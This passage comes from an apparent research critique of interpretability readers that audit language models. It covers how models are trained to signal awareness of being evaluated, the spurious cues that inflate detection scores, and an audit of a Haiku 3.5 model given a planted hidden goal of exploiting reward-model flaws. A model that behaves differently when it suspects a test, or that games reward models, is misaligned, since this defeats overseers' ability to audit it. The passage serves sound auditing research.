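| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These medians are too high. The researchers selected the versions by their scores on the same datasets, and the BBH scores can be reached without any awareness. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562.

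The activation oracle's training may also have added little. When the researchers switched that training off, the median for the same question fell to 0.362. Reversing the answers would raise it to 0.638, slightly above the oracle's 0.632, but an auditor without labels would not know to reverse them. With the best choice of question and layer, the untrained version reached 0.580.

### Whether planted content resembles learned content

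The low scores are evidence against the readers only if the sign is a good label for evaluation awareness, and it seems to capture one kind of awareness better than another. The sign tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts where the model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely on requests for harmful help. A reader that correctly detected the model's suspicion about harmful requests would therefore score lower for doing so.

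The model may also have learned to recognise the format of its training examples, in which the sign accompanied benchmark questions but not ordinary conversations. On two datasets in which the model uses tools, a format largely missing from that training, the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of answers even when the system prompt described an evaluation.

The design still has an advantage over planting a secret word. The original model already recognised many test questions, so the training mainly had to add a way to signal this. A planted secret is entirely new to the model and may be unusually easy to find. Minder and others reported in 2025 that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that mixing ordinary text into the training largely removes them. A reader that finds planted secrets may be detecting such traces, and it might not find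 content that the model learned gradually from varied data, because that content might not leave them.

The verbalizer's own weights can also contain the planted content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a Haiku 3.5 model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and they initialized their natural language autoencoder from a copy of that model. None of the autoencoder's later training data mentioned the planted documents, but the copied weights had already been trained on them. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the fictional study behind the supposed flaws, even when the prompt was only a general question about hidden goals. The researchers interpret this as the training drawing out knowledge the model already had. But the verbalizer may have supplied some of it from its own weights, as verbalizers did in the reversed PersonaQA test. Giving the verbalizer activations from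 an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions the study when the target model has never learned about it.

The result also depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained two thirds of the way through named specific biases but not their common cause. An auditor who had tried only the later layer would have missed the explanation, even though the developers had planted it.
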